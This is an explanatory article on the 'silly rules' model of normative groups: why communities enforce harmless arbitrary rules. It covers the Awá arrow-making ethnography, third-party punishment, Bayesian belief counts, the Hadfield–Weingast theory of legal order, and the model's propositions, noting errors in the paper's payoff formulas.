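# The silly-rules model: how arbitrary rules can show whether a group enforces its important ones

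## Rules that protect people and rules that do not

The silly-rules model is a mathematical account of why human groups enforce some rules even though breaking them harms nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), a preprint by two computer scientists at Berkeley and a legal scholar at Toronto, presents the model, and the 2019 conference version repeats it with small changes. The paper was written for researchers who want artificial agents to learn human norms by observation, but it models a group without police, whose members depend on one another to punish rule-breakers. This arrangement comes from a theory of law that Gillian Hadfield had earlier developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast.

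Punishing someone takes time, may make the punisher an enemy and, where the penalty is expulsion, loses the group a member. The benefit is easy to see when the offence is theft or violence, and most social science on norms deals with rules of this kind, such as fair sharing or leaving other people's property alone. But groups also punish many other things. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, coded ethnographic documents from 131 largely non-industrial societies, and their list of offences includes breaches of food rules and religious rules as well as adultery, rape and cowardice in war. The content of food and religious rules varies from place to place. Hawaiian horticulturalists forbade men and women to eat together and kept separate eating houses, while in Marshallese fishing communities men and women ate together and several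 families cooked in the same house. The penalties can be severe. According to an account that Garfield and colleagues quote, the Balinese village of Tenganan expelled anyone who broke one of its taboos or married an outsider, and the exiles had formed a small village just outside the main gate. If a shared meal hurts no one, it is unclear why a group would put effort into preventing it.

### Important rules and silly rules

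Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one person's obedience to it directly benefits someone else. They give the example of speed limits, since a driver who keeps to the limit lowers other road users' risk of an accident. A rule is silly if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, as with a dress code that requires a head covering in public. Passers-by may take offence at a bare head, and may well punish it, but it does not affect them materially.

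The authors call "silly" a shocking label, which they chose to draw attention to a distinction they thought the literature had overlooked. It implies no judgement about what a rule means to the people who follow it. A rule requiring head coverings can express deep religious conviction and still be classed as silly, because the definition counts material effects on other people and leaves out meaning and offence.

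This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "silly" because it includes any rule that protects only the person who obeys it, however sensible the rule may be. The word "direct" is also necessary, because the model argues that silly rules benefit a group indirectly, through what members learn from watching their enforcement. Without that word, every silly rule would count as important.

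Silly rules are also easy to confuse with arbitrary ones, some of which protect people. Whether a country drives on the left or the right is arbitrary, but a driver who ignores the choice endangers everyone else on the road. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) lists handshakes, eating with the right hand and wearing black at funerals as norms whose content could have been different, but notes that a norm with an arbitrary origin may still be useful. Religious rules on diet and hygiene, for instance, may have protected communities from disease long before anyone understood why. Calling a food taboo silly is therefore an empirical claim, and it may be wrong.

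A rule can move from one class to the other when circumstances change. Hadfield gave the example of face masks in a September 2020 talk, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute wrote up as *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* A year earlier, someone who wore a mask outside would have broken an unspoken rule of dress, but by the time of the talk, she said, wearing one was "not silly at all".

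Hadfield's wording has since become stronger. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, describes silly rules as arbitrary norms that have no bearing on material well-being but that groups treat as meaningful and enforce vigorously. It adds that such rules are essential to the stability of a normative system. This claim is part of the theory and should be kept out of the definition. It also goes further than the 2018 paper, which found that silly rules helped groups under uncertainty, provided that the burden they imposed was small enough.

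### The Awá arrow-makers

Researchers find their own norms hard to see, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their main illustration from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon whose life is very different from that of the paper's readers. The observations come from *Ontology of the self and material culture* (2010) by Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, who worked among the Awá between 2005 and 2009, when the spread of shotguns already threatened arrow-making.

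As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell the ethnography, Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each man cuts his arrows to suit his height, making them 1.4 to 1.7 metres long. The men sometimes share bamboo for the points but never share arrows, and a man's arrows are buried with him. They use only dark feathers. They smoke the shaft, point and feathers over a grill, then always keep the finished arrows warm in smoke, except for those they store in bundles in the rafters. Smoke may well make a shaft harder and straighter, but it is hard to see what it does for a feather or why an arrow should have to stay warm. The men also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows, about 45 a trip, and used 9, shooting most of the game with a shotgun instead.

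The paper considers what an artificial system would do if it learned arrow-making by watching the Awá. A system that worked out the purpose of an arrow, and kept only the steps that serve it, would break Awá norms by leaving out the smoked feathers and the surplus arrows.

That conclusion holds only if the practices are rules, and their uselessness alone doesn't show that they are. People do useless things out of habit, out of pride in a craft, or because they mistakenly believe those things work. An outsider may also have missed a practice's function. A practice is a rule if other people treat a departure from it as an offence, and the only evidence of that here is the treatment of one man. He makes his arrows 2.3 metres long and puts brightly coloured feathers on them, and others mock him. He disregards what bright feathers mean to the Awá, who associate them with spirits and ancestors.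 Only women work with these feathers, making them into the headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals.

The mockery is better evidence than the lack of function, but there is little of it. It concerns the length of the arrows and the colour of the feathers. Nobody in the story skips the smoking or sets out with only five arrows, so the case does not show what would happen to a man who did. It is also unclear whether the others are reacting to the arrows or to the man himself, who may already have been an outcast. The ethnographers describe him as the only one who does not socialise with the rest of the village, and they read his arrows as a further sign that he is losing his "Awá-ness".

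The ethnographers also reached a different conclusion. Hernando and colleagues argue that neither function nor symbolism alone can explain the arrows, and that making and using them is inseparable from an Awá man's sense of self. Both groups of researchers hold that usefulness does not account for the practice, but only Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as part of a system of rules with penalties. They offer the case as a thought experiment, and it works well enough as one.

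### Punishment by people who were not harmed

When villagers mock a man for his feathers, they are engaging in third-party punishment, which is punishment of a rule-breaker by someone the violation did not harm. In direct punishment, the injured person retaliates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard third-party punishment as the distinctive feature of human groups, because it widens the range of acts that a group can deter. A victim who is weak or alone may be unable to deter anyone, but a potential thief has more to fear when onlookers will take the victim's side.

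*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that when third parties do the sanctioning, people can also be punished for transgressions that have no identifiable victim. Breaking a silly rule injures nobody, so anyone who punishes it is a third party, and an onlooker need not wonder whether the punisher was acting on a personal grievance.

In laboratory experiments, many people will pay to punish others even when their own earnings are not at stake. *Third-party punishment and social norms*, by Fehr and Fischbacher, reports that almost two-thirds of participants in this position punished breaches of an equal-sharing norm, and punished larger breaches more. Up to about 60% punished breaches of a cooperation norm. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Garfield and colleagues cite a study of 333 customary court cases among the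 Enga of Papua New Guinea, in which third parties often played important roles, and a study of 444 transgressions among the Mentawai of Indonesia, which found no evidence that third parties punished wrongdoers.

In the model, a group member called the victim (whether or not she is harmed) meets an outsider, the scofflaw, who can keep or break a rule while another member, the bystander, looks on. The scofflaw keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains from compliance and loses from a violation. She can avoid the risk by leaving the group, which brings her neither gain nor loss. If the possible gain and loss are equal in size and taking part involves no other loss, she is better off staying only if more than half of the bystanders she will meet are punishers. She does not know this share, which is the group's enforcement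 rate, so she has to estimate it from the people she has met.

A member can make two mistakes: leaving a group that is sound, or staying in one that has stopped protecting her. According to the model, silly rules make both mistakes less likely because they give members more occasions to see whether bystanders punish violations. Breaking a silly rule has no material effect, so a member who sees it go unpunished learns this without being harmed. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Hadfield phrased the members' question in her 2020 talk as "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?" Members can answer it sooner in a group with many silly rules. However, punishers have to keep showing that they will punish violations that don't matter in themselves, and if this burden is too great, the group would be better off with fewer such rules. The reasoning also assumes that the people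 who punish someone for going bareheaded are the same people who would punish a theft.

### A belief as two counts

A member can represent her belief about the enforcement rate with two counts, the number of punishers she has seen (α) and the number of non-punishers (β). Her best estimate of the rate is α/(α + β). With each new observation, she adds one to the matching count. This addition is all that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, requires. Statisticians call a belief of this form a beta distribution.

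Her starting counts express how strongly she holds her opinion before the next observation. They need not record real encounters, so they can be fractions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two starting points. Counts of 30:20 represent a long-settled group whose members have plenty of experience with one another. Counts of 1.2:0.8 represent a group after a belief shock, a sudden loss of members' confidence in their estimate. Both give an estimate of 0.6, since 30/50 and 1.2/2 are equal, but the first opinion has the weight of fifty observations and the second has the weight of two, so a single encounter changes the second estimate much more.

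| Starting counts (punishers : non-punishers) | Estimate at the start | After one more punisher | After one more non-punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 : 20 | 0.60 | 31/51 = 0.61 | 30/51 = 0.59 |
| 1.2 : 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.2/3 = 0.73 | 1.2/3 = 0.40 |

The member with the settled belief would have to meet eleven non-punishers in a row before her estimate fell below one half, while the member with the shaken belief would have to meet only one. If the true enforcement rate is still 0.6, four in ten members with the shaken belief will meet a non-punisher at their next encounter and conclude that the group is probably no longer worth belonging to, although it is. Some of them may stay a little longer to learn more, which they couldn't do after leaving.

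They need more observations. Suppose a member with the shaken belief sees ten more bystanders in the true proportion, six punishers and four non-punishers. Her counts become 7.2:4.8. Her estimate is still 0.6, but one more non-punisher would now lower it only to 0.55, so she has no reason to leave. If all her interactions fall under important rules, she has to risk a real loss in each of the ten encounters in which she is the victim. If nine in ten fall under silly rules, she can expect only one of the ten to involve any such risk.

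## The theory of legal order on which the model is built

The silly-rules model is built on the assumption that a group can enforce rules without police, which Hadfield and Weingast defended in *What Is Law? A Coordination Model of the Characteristics of Legal Order* (2012). Economists and political scientists usually treat law as a set of rules that a government enforces. Hadfield and Weingast instead set two conditions for law, neither of which specifies who punishes violations. An identifiable institution must deliberately classify some actions as wrongful, and people must, to a significant extent, refrain from those actions as a result. The institution can be a supreme court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village. The first condition separates law from customs that developed without anyone choosing them.

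To show that ordinary people can do all of it, Hadfield and Weingast built a game with one potential wrongdoer and two potential victims.

### One seller and two buyers

In each period, two buyers each pay a seller in advance for a good. The seller sometimes gets a chance to save money on one of the deliveries, perhaps by changing the packaging or the carrier, but some ways of saving money make the good worthless to the buyer. The buyers deal with him separately. Cheating one does not harm the other, and neither cares what happens to the other. The story need not be about trade. The seller could be a feudal lord who might take more than his share of the harvest, and the buyers could be his serfs.

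A buyer's only weapon is to stop buying for a period. Let P be the price, s the amount the seller saves by cheating, and δ the weight he gives to next period's money compared with this period's. A boycott by one buyer costs him the profit he would have made from her, which is worth δ(P − s) to him now. He will cheat if s is larger than that. Two boycotts cost him twice as much. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, an earlier draft of the article, assume that the saving is large enough to outweigh one boycott but too small to outweigh two:

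δP/(1 + δ) < s < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

Suppose the price is 10, the saving from cheating is 6 and δ is 0.9. One boycott then costs the seller 3.6, which is less than he saves, so cheating pays unless a second boycott raises his loss to 7.2.

A buyer who wants protection therefore needs the other buyer to punish the seller on her behalf. But a buyer who boycotts also loses out, because the model assumes that buyers would rather keep buying from a seller who cheats at every opportunity than not buy at all. If the good is worth 15, its price is 10, and the seller can cheat a given buyer in one period out of five, she still gains 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 per period on average, which she gives up whenever she boycotts.

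### Why the buyers fail to punish together

The buyers could adopt a simple plan: both boycott whenever either has been cheated. Hadfield and Weingast give two reasons why it would fail.

One problem is that the threat of a boycott is not credible. Once the seller has cheated, the buyer has already taken the loss. A boycott would cost her more money and would not change what the seller stands to gain by cheating again. Both buyers would do better to accept the loss and keep buying, and the seller knows this.

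The other reason is that the buyers do not know what the plan requires of them. Each judges deliveries by her own standard, called her idiosyncratic logic, which nobody else can work out with reasonable effort. For example, a manufacturer who has stopped keeping stock may need her parts on the exact day, while every other customer is content to wait a few days. A short delay seriously wrongs her but looks normal to the other buyer, who therefore cannot tell whether a boycott is due. Letting each buyer announce when she has been wronged would not solve the problem, because the seller cannot avoid wronging her if he can't predict what she will object to. Earlier models of boycotts, including one Weingast co-wrote in 1990, assumed that everyone already agreed on what counted as cheating.

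### How a public classification helps

Hadfield and Weingast add an institution, which they call a common logic, that classifies deliveries as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. When a buyer thinks the seller has wronged her, she complains and the institution announces its ruling. In the next period, each buyer decides whether to boycott. Since the seller and both buyers can study what the institution has published, they all predict the same ruling in a new case. The buyers now have a common signal for a boycott, and the seller knows what will trigger one.

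The buyers need not agree with every ruling. What matters to each is how often the institution will condemn the acts that she herself considers wrongful. Call this share r, and let w be the probability that an undeterred seller will wrong her in a given period. If she is certain that boycotting now will deter the seller from every officially wrongful act in future, a one-period boycott is worth its cost when

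r × wV × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − w)V − P

where V is the value of the good. The right-hand side is the trade she forgoes, and the left-hand side is the protection she gains from the next period onwards. With the numbers above, and the same δ for the buyer, the boycott costs her 2. An institution that always agreed with her would save her 3 a period, which is worth 27 in all after discounting. She should therefore boycott if r is at least 2/27, or about 7%. The threshold is this low because she gives up one period's trade in return for protection that never ends. It rises if she is less patient or less often wronged, and also if she doubts that the other buyer will join in.

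That doubt makes the threat credible. A buyer's r is private, and it can change as the institution publishes more rulings. Each buyer expects the other to join a boycott only while the institution still suits the other. If one buyer lets an officially wrongful act go unpunished, the other buyer and the seller conclude that the institution no longer suits her. They expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller goes back to cheating. So a buyer punishes a wrong done to someone else to stop the others from drawing that conclusion. She does it to protect herself in the future, since in the model she has no sense of justice or sympathy.

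These strategies form an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to depart from them, only if the seller expects to lose more from a joint boycott than he saves by cheating, after allowing for the chance that one buyer will not take part. The institution's judgments must also match each buyer's often enough, and each buyer must think it likely enough that the other finds the institution acceptable. The seller then avoids every act that the institution would condemn, though he can still do things that a buyer considers wrong but the institution does not.

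This proves that such an order can exist, which is all Hadfield and Weingast claim. They do not model how a group would come to have the institution or choose between rival ones. The number of buyers also matters a great deal. When there are only two and both must act, neither can leave the punishing to the other. In a larger group, each member might hope that enough others would punish without her. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that they have not solved this problem. They expect that shirking would still have some drawback, because it would weaken other people's confidence in the order, and they suggest that free riding may be one reason why states took over enforcement.

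### The attributes of law

Legal philosophers have long listed features that a system of rules needs to count as law. Lon Fuller's 1964 list has eight, including generality, clarity and stability. Philosophers often defend such features on moral grounds, or because people cannot follow rules they cannot know. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a group also needs many of these features to keep volunteers punishing those who break its rules.

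Several of the features help a buyer to estimate r. She has to judge whether the institution will protect her in situations that have not yet arisen and that only she may be able to foresee. Rules must therefore be general. She cannot use a list of past verdicts unless she can generalise from it, but she can apply a rule that any delivery more than four days after the contract date is late to deliveries of every kind. Rules must also be stable, or current rulings would be little help in predicting future protection. They must be prospective, meaning that they apply to future conduct, because the seller cannot comply with a rule that the institution invents afterwards. The institution must also apply the rules it announces.

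Because both buyers have to take part in the boycott, the rules must address the interests of both. If the institution recognised only wrongs against A, B would have no reason to boycott. Hadfield and Weingast call this universality, but it requires neither equal treatment nor protection for people whose help in punishing is unnecessary. In their example, A and B belong to the elite and a third buyer is a peasant. If A and B can deter the seller by themselves, the rules can ignore wrongs against the peasant.

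Clarity matters because the order depends on what people infer when someone fails to punish. If everyone knows that an act was wrongful, they can infer that a buyer who doesn't join the boycott no longer accepts the institution. If the act might have been permissible, she may simply have read the rule differently, and the others learn much less from her failure to boycott. Rules can be complicated as long as somebody can settle doubtful cases, so the authors conclude that there must be one recognised source of final rulings, which they call an authoritative steward. They suggest that this is why a legal system in a complex society generally has a single supreme court. Impersonality serves the same purpose. A ruling should not depend on who makes it, and whoever makes it should have no stake in the result, because otherwise the parties would find rulings harder to predict.

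The argument for open proceedings rests on the buyers' private standards. The institution cannot know in advance why a two-day delay ruins one manufacturer, so that manufacturer needs a chance to explain. A buyer who expects a hearing can be more confident that the rulings will reflect her circumstances.

These arguments differ in strength. Universality and the ability to predict rulings follow fairly directly from the condition on r. The model assumes that classification is clear, so it shows that clarity is enough for the equilibrium but not how much ambiguity a group could survive. Hadfield and Weingast suspect the limit is low. They present their claims about open process and equal treatment as conjectures.

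### Iceland, the gold fields and medieval merchants

*Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2013) uses this model to reinterpret the well-known cases of medieval Iceland, California during the gold rush, and the merchants of medieval Europe and the Muslim Mediterranean.

Iceland has the clearest counterpart to the model's institution. From about 930, people from all over the country met for two weeks each June at an assembly called the Alþingi. Its legislative council of 39 chieftains and their advisers reviewed and amended the laws, and every three years it appointed a Lawspeaker to recite and clarify them. According to Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law*, the Icelandic Commonwealth relied on private institutions and market mechanisms instead of a coercive state from 930 to 1262, so there was no government to carry out judgments. The Lawspeaker therefore did roughly what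 the common logic does in the model. He stated the rules in public and settled doubts about them, but left others to enforce them.

Miners in California set up their own courts because the federal government had passed no law on mineral rights. The courts had no official status, so their rulings depended on the miners' willingness to act on them. Medieval merchants had guilds and a body of commercial rules known as the law merchant, and they could refuse to trade with anyone who cheated.

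The cases are good evidence that people can live under deliberately declared rules without a central enforcer. They are much weaker evidence for the model's explanation of why people enforced those rules. An Icelander or a miner may have helped to punish wrongs against others because he feared that holding back would destroy confidence in the law, but he might equally have acted out of loyalty, anger or hope of gain. Hadfield and Weingast themselves describe a rival explanation for the merchants. In the economist Avner Greif's model of the eleventh-century Maghribi traders, a merchant who refuses to hire a dishonest agent gives up nothing, because the agent would cheat him too, so he needs no special motive to punish the agent. Kerekes and Williamson interpret the Icelandic case through Friedrich Hayek's theory of competition as a process of discovery.

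The choice of cases is also a problem. Historians and economists know these communities because order lasted there for a time, and a fair test would also need communities that had a public classification and fell apart. Masten and Prufer (2014) argue that much of the literature on institutions explains why one arrangement appeared at one time and place, when it should offer a theory of why arrangements vary and change. Their example is the law merchant, which was replaced by state courts that lacked most of the qualities scholars had admired in it.

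### Whether states also depend on volunteers

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, use the record of foreign aid to examine whether a state can do without voluntary enforcement. For two decades, international agencies had tried to establish the rule of law in poor countries and former communist ones, mostly by reproducing the institutions of rich democracies, namely written laws, trained judges and police. Most of these efforts failed. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rule of law is an equilibrium that depends not only on such institutions but also on what people believe and do, including whether ordinary citizens withdraw their cooperation from wrongdoers or damage their reputations. They add that ancient Athens had considerable legal order without a specialised enforcement agency.

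The failures fit this account, but they also fit others. Hadfield and Weingast discuss scholars who blame a lack of political support or neglect of local conditions. A corrupt police force may also fail for reasons that have little to do with citizens' beliefs about one another.

Econlib summarises their position as saying that a government cannot sustain law unless people expect one another to enforce it. In the 2012 article they had presented this as a suspicion and given two reasons for it. The first is that a state that relies on force alone has to pay enforcers, then pay others to make sure the enforcers obey the rules, and so on, so its costs rise rapidly. It could try to save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them much more harshly. The second is that such a state would not need to make its rules acceptable to the people who live under them, so it could enforce a dictator's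 orders as easily as laws. This second reason is about what deserves to be called law, and it does not show that a regime of pure force would collapse.

The groups in the silly-rules model have no state, so the model relies only on the narrower result that voluntary punishment can support a set of known rules, not on this larger claim.

### What the silly-rules model keeps and drops

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep two features of the 2012 theory and change most of the rest. The rules are still fixed and known to everyone, and enforcement still depends entirely on members who choose to punish or are disposed to do so. The joint boycott also partly survives. The scofflaw responds only to the bystander's type, but they say this can be read as a group in which the victim always punishes and her punishment deters wrongdoers only if the bystander joins in.

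| | Legal order (2012) | Silly rules (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a wrong | Members disagree privately; an institution rules in public | Everyone classifies every act in the same way |
| Whether to punish | A buyer decides each time | Punishers always punish and non-punishers never do |
| What members are unsure of | Whether the other buyer still accepts the institution | What share of the group are punishers |
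| Effect of one failure to punish | No more joint boycotts | A lower estimate of the enforcement rate |
| Cost of showing willingness | A period's trade, but only after a wrong | A small cost in every interaction |
| What a dissatisfied member can do | Stop boycotting | Leave the group |

The later silly-rules model leaves out private disagreement. Everyone already knows how each act will be classed, so nobody needs an institution such as a Lawspeaker. This makes the model easier to apply to custom, which the 2012 definition of legal order excludes. In the story of the Awá arrow-makers, for instance, no authority declares a rule about feathers, and the model does not require one. However, the model does not cover groups whose members disagree over whether someone has broken a rule.

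The buyers in the 2012 model were already uncertain about each other, but each had only one partner, and a single missed boycott resolved the uncertainty. A member of a larger group meets many bystanders and learns a little from each, so she needs the two running counts of punishers and non-punishers.

The change also addresses a problem in the earlier theory. When the 2012 equilibrium works perfectly, the seller never commits an officially wrongful act, so the buyers never boycott. Because they never see each other punish, either buyer could lose faith in the institution without the other noticing, and the order could decay for a long time before a violation exposed its weakness. The silly-rules model has no punishment in equilibrium either, but in every interaction punishers give up some of their payoff to signal that they are punishers, before anyone can break a rule. Members can therefore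 keep checking whether others are willing to punish, and silly rules let them check more often.

### Why anyone would enforce a silly rule

In the 2012 theory, a buyer supports the institution because it condemns enough of the acts that harm her. A silly rule condemns acts that harm nobody else, so it adds nothing to r and gives her no further reason to defend the institution.

The 2012 game excludes silly rules. The institution judges a delivery only after a buyer complains, and a buyer complains only if she believes the delivery has deprived her of its value. Breaking a silly rule does her no harm, so she has no reason to report it. In the 2011 draft, Hadfield and Weingast explicitly set aside cases in which the institution would condemn an act that the buyer herself does not consider wrongful. These cases include breaches of silly rules.

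The theory can be extended to silly rules, though, because even in its original form a buyer punishes to show support for the whole system rather than because of the particular wrong. When the seller cheats B, A loses nothing, but she joins the boycott because others would think she had given up on the system if she didn't. If that system also included a dress code, she could have the same motive for punishing someone who went bareheaded. Members would then enforce all the rules for the protection that the important ones provide, so they would have no such reason to enforce a set made up only of silly rules.

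Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not make this argument. Their closest reply is a remark that their work concerns the "systemic functionality" of rules that have no direct function individually. They also predict that all human societies are likely to develop silly rules, for good functional reasons. This explains what a group gains from such rules, but not why a given bystander would take the trouble to enforce one, since everyone in the group benefits from the information whether or not she helps to supply it. The model fixes who punishes, so this question doesn't arise in it. To defend the assumption that punishers signal their type, they cite Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), who showed that such signals can support a stable population in which non-punishers cannot free-ride on the others. But that result concerns punishment that brings a group material benefits through cooperation, and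 enforcing a dress code brings none directly.

The motive from the 2012 theory could fill this gap, but only if onlookers think that a member who ignores a bare head might also ignore a theft. If they think she just finds the dress code pointless, she loses nothing by ignoring the breach. Hadfield and Weingast saw the same danger in ambiguous rules, where a member who does not join a boycott may only have interpreted the case differently. A silly rule is therefore most informative when a group's members do not regard it as silly, or at least believe that anyone who fails to enforce one rule will fail to enforce others.

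## The model and the proof

The silly-rules model assumes that a member who enforces one rule enforces all of them, and that members never switch between being punishers and non-punishers. Members know from the start what the rules are, what each outcome is worth, and how often each kind of rule comes up. Only the enforcement rate θ is unknown. Members learn about it over repeated rounds of interaction, and they can leave before each round.

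### One round

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide a round into seven steps:

1. Each member decides whether to stay or leave. A member who leaves gets 0.
2. Chance pairs up the members who stay and picks a rule for each pair.
3. Punishers pay the signalling cost c to show that they will punish, and the other players see the signal.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the victim and the other the bystander.
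5. The players learn whether the rule is important or silly.
6. The scofflaw keeps the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
7. The victim and the bystander collect their payoffs.

A member therefore has to commit before she knows whom she will meet. If she could see her partner's signal first, she would avoid non-punishers and never suffer a loss. The share of punishers in the group would then matter much less to her.

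The signal comes before roles are assigned, so she learns her partner's type whether she is the victim or the bystander. It also comes before anyone knows which kind of rule applies, so she learns as much from an interaction under a silly rule as from one under an important rule. The model assumes that signals are honest, so the scofflaw's behaviour only confirms what she already knows.

The paper states that "all players" observe the signals, which must mean the players in one interaction. If every member of the group saw every signal, they could count the punishers, and nobody would be uncertain after the first round.

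### What a round is worth

Let R be the size of the victim's possible gain or loss under an important rule. Leaving aside the cost of signalling, the payoffs are:

| | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, if the bystander is a punisher | +R | 0 |
| Victim, if the bystander is a non-punisher | −R | 0 |
| Bystander | 0 | 0 |

A punisher also loses c in every interaction, because she has to signal before she knows her role. The payoff formulas in both versions of the paper do not match this description. They use 2t − 1 for both R and c, which equals +1 for a punisher (t = 1) and −1 for a non-punisher (t = 0). This is right for R, which the victim either gains or loses, but wrong for c, which only a punisher loses. As written, the formulas add c to a punisher's payoff when she is the bystander and subtract c from a non-punisher's payoff in the same role. Subtracting t × c from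 each member's payoff gives what the text describes.

In the conference version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did correct a related mistake from the preprint. The preprint defines an interaction as important whenever its payoff differs from zero, so any interaction in which signalling lowered a punisher's payoff would be important. In the conference version, the definition uses only the reward R. Neither mistake affects the paper's two propositions, because one holds for any value of an important interaction and the other sets c to zero.

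With c at zero, a victim under an important rule can expect

θR − (1 − θ)R = (2θ − 1)R

which is positive only if θ is more than 0.5. If a violation hurt her twice as much as compliance helped her, she would need an enforcement rate above two-thirds. A punisher who had to pay for her signals would also need a higher rate.

Members discount future payoffs by a factor γ, which works like δ in the game with the seller and the two buyers. If γ is 0.9, an income of 1 per round for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A member is the victim in half of her interactions, so in a group with only important rules, staying for ever is worth

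V(θ) = (2θ − 1)R / (2(1 − γ))

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is +1 if θ is 0.6 and −1 if θ is 0.4. Leaving is worth 0, so a member who knew θ would stay in the first case and leave in the second. But she has only her counts of punishers and non-punishers.

### Why a member who leaves does not come back

The model allows a member to sit out one round and return for the next, but she never has a reason to. She meets nobody while she is away, so her belief about θ stays the same. If leaving was her best choice in one round, it is still her best choice in the next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call leaving "retirement." Members also assume that θ never changes, although it may shift as people leave. Without this assumption, a member might expect the group to improve while she was away and return to check.

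Statisticians call this kind of problem a one-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler can either play a machine with unknown odds or take a known payoff, and she learns about the machine only by playing it. This is also an optimal stopping problem, because the gambler only has to decide when to stop playing.

In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (1979), Berry and Fristedt proved that a gambler who takes the known payoff once should keep taking it if the weights she gives to successive rounds are "regular". *Prior Ordering and Monotonicity in Dirichlet Bandits* (2011) states this condition in full. Let T₁ be the combined weight of all the rounds, T₂ the combined weight of all but the first, and so on. The weights are regular if T₂² is at least T₁ × T₃, T₃² is at least T₂ × T₄, and so on. With a constant discount factor, the two sides are equal, so the condition holds.

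The condition rules out cases in which waiting makes sense. Suppose the first of many rounds counted ten times as much as any later one. A member with slight doubts about the group could sensibly sit out that round and join afterwards, when mistakes would matter less and she could still use what she learned. With a constant discount factor, she never has this opportunity.

Members take part in an "infinite" sequence of interactions in the preprint and a "finite" one in the conference version. The theorem makes leaving final in both cases, because the weights are still regular if the rounds stop at a fixed date.

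The best time to leave depends on a cut-off. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) analyzes a simple case where a risky option is either good, with an expected payoff of 1, or bad, with an expected payoff of −1, and a safe option pays 0. The best plan is to keep choosing the risky option until the probability that it is good falls to a certain level, then switch permanently to the safe one. A group member's cut-off is more complicated because θ can take any value from 0 to 1, and she has to consider how much evidence she has as well as what it suggests. If two members estimate θ at 0.45, the one who has met fewer people has more reason to stay, since her next few encounters could still change her mind.

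### Adding silly interactions without removing important ones

The density d is the probability that an interaction falls under a silly rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that silly interactions come on top of the important ones, in the same stretch of time. A group with a density of 0.9 therefore has ten interactions in the time that a group without silly rules has one, and on average one of the ten is important. They make this assumption to compare groups that differ only in how much their members can observe. If the number of interactions were fixed, a higher density would leave fewer important ones, and members would have less to gain or lose.

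More interactions in the same time means less time between them, so a member should discount less from one to the next. Proposition 1 gives the discount factor that keeps the total value of important interactions the same. Let E be the expected payoff of an important interaction. In a group without silly rules, a member who stays for ever can expect

E(1 + γ + γ² + …) = E/(1 − γ)

At density d, each interaction is important with probability 1 − d. With a new discount factor γ_d, the total is

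(1 − d)E(1 + γ_d + γ_d² + …) = (1 − d)E/(1 − γ_d)

The two totals are equal if 1 − γ_d = (1 − d)(1 − γ), or

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

If γ and d are both 0.9, γ_d is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Without silly rules, the total is E/0.1 = 10E. With silly rules, it is 0.1 × E/0.01, which is also 10E. If the member kept discounting by 0.9 at each interaction, the total with silly rules would be only 0.1 × E/0.1 = E.

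The formula can also be written as γ_d = d + (1 − d)γ, an average of 1 and γ weighted by how often the two kinds of interaction occur. So on average, it is as if time passed only during important interactions.

Proposition 1 sets up a fair comparison and is not evidence that silly rules leave important interactions undisturbed. In a real group, time spent disciplining someone for his clothes might be taken from trade or hunting. If silly interactions displaced important ones, a member would meet the same number of people whatever the density of silly rules, and would learn her partner's type each time. Silly rules would then make learning safer but no faster, and would give her fewer chances to benefit from an honest group.

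Both versions of the paper prove the proposition by summing over an infinite number of rounds, although the conference version describes the sequence as finite. If the rounds stopped at a fixed date, the formula would be slightly off. Over ten timesteps, with γ and d at 0.9, the total is 6.51E without silly rules and 6.34E with them. Treating γ as the probability of another round reconciles the two descriptions. The sequence then ends at an unknown time, and the infinite sum is the payoff a member can expect before it ends.

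### Why the value of perfect information disappears

Proposition 1 compares members who stay forever. Members who can leave benefit from silly rules because the rules help them decide whether to leave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure how much this decision could improve by the value of perfect information, which is how much more a member would expect to gain if she knew θ exactly. Berry and Kertz (1991), in *Worth of perfect information in bernoulli bandits*, had already compared an ordinary gambler with a perfectly informed one in such problems.

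A perfectly informed member stays if V(θ) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so she gets V(θ) or 0, whichever is larger. Suppose a member has starting counts of 1.2:0.8, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9. With perfect information, her expected payoff, averaged over her beliefs about θ, would be 1.81. If she stayed for ever whatever she observed, it would be 1. Perfect information is therefore worth at most 0.81 to her, and less if she can learn from experience.

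Proposition 2 states that, when c is zero, the value of perfect information approaches zero as d approaches 1. This is true for any starting counts and any discount factor below 1. Working out a member's best plan would be difficult, so the proof uses a simple plan that she could follow and shows that it does almost as well as perfect information when silly rules are very common. The best plan must do at least as well as the simple one.

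Under the simple plan, the member stays for a trial period of 1/√(1 − d) rounds. If her estimate of θ is below one half at the end of the trial, she leaves permanently. Otherwise she stays forever.

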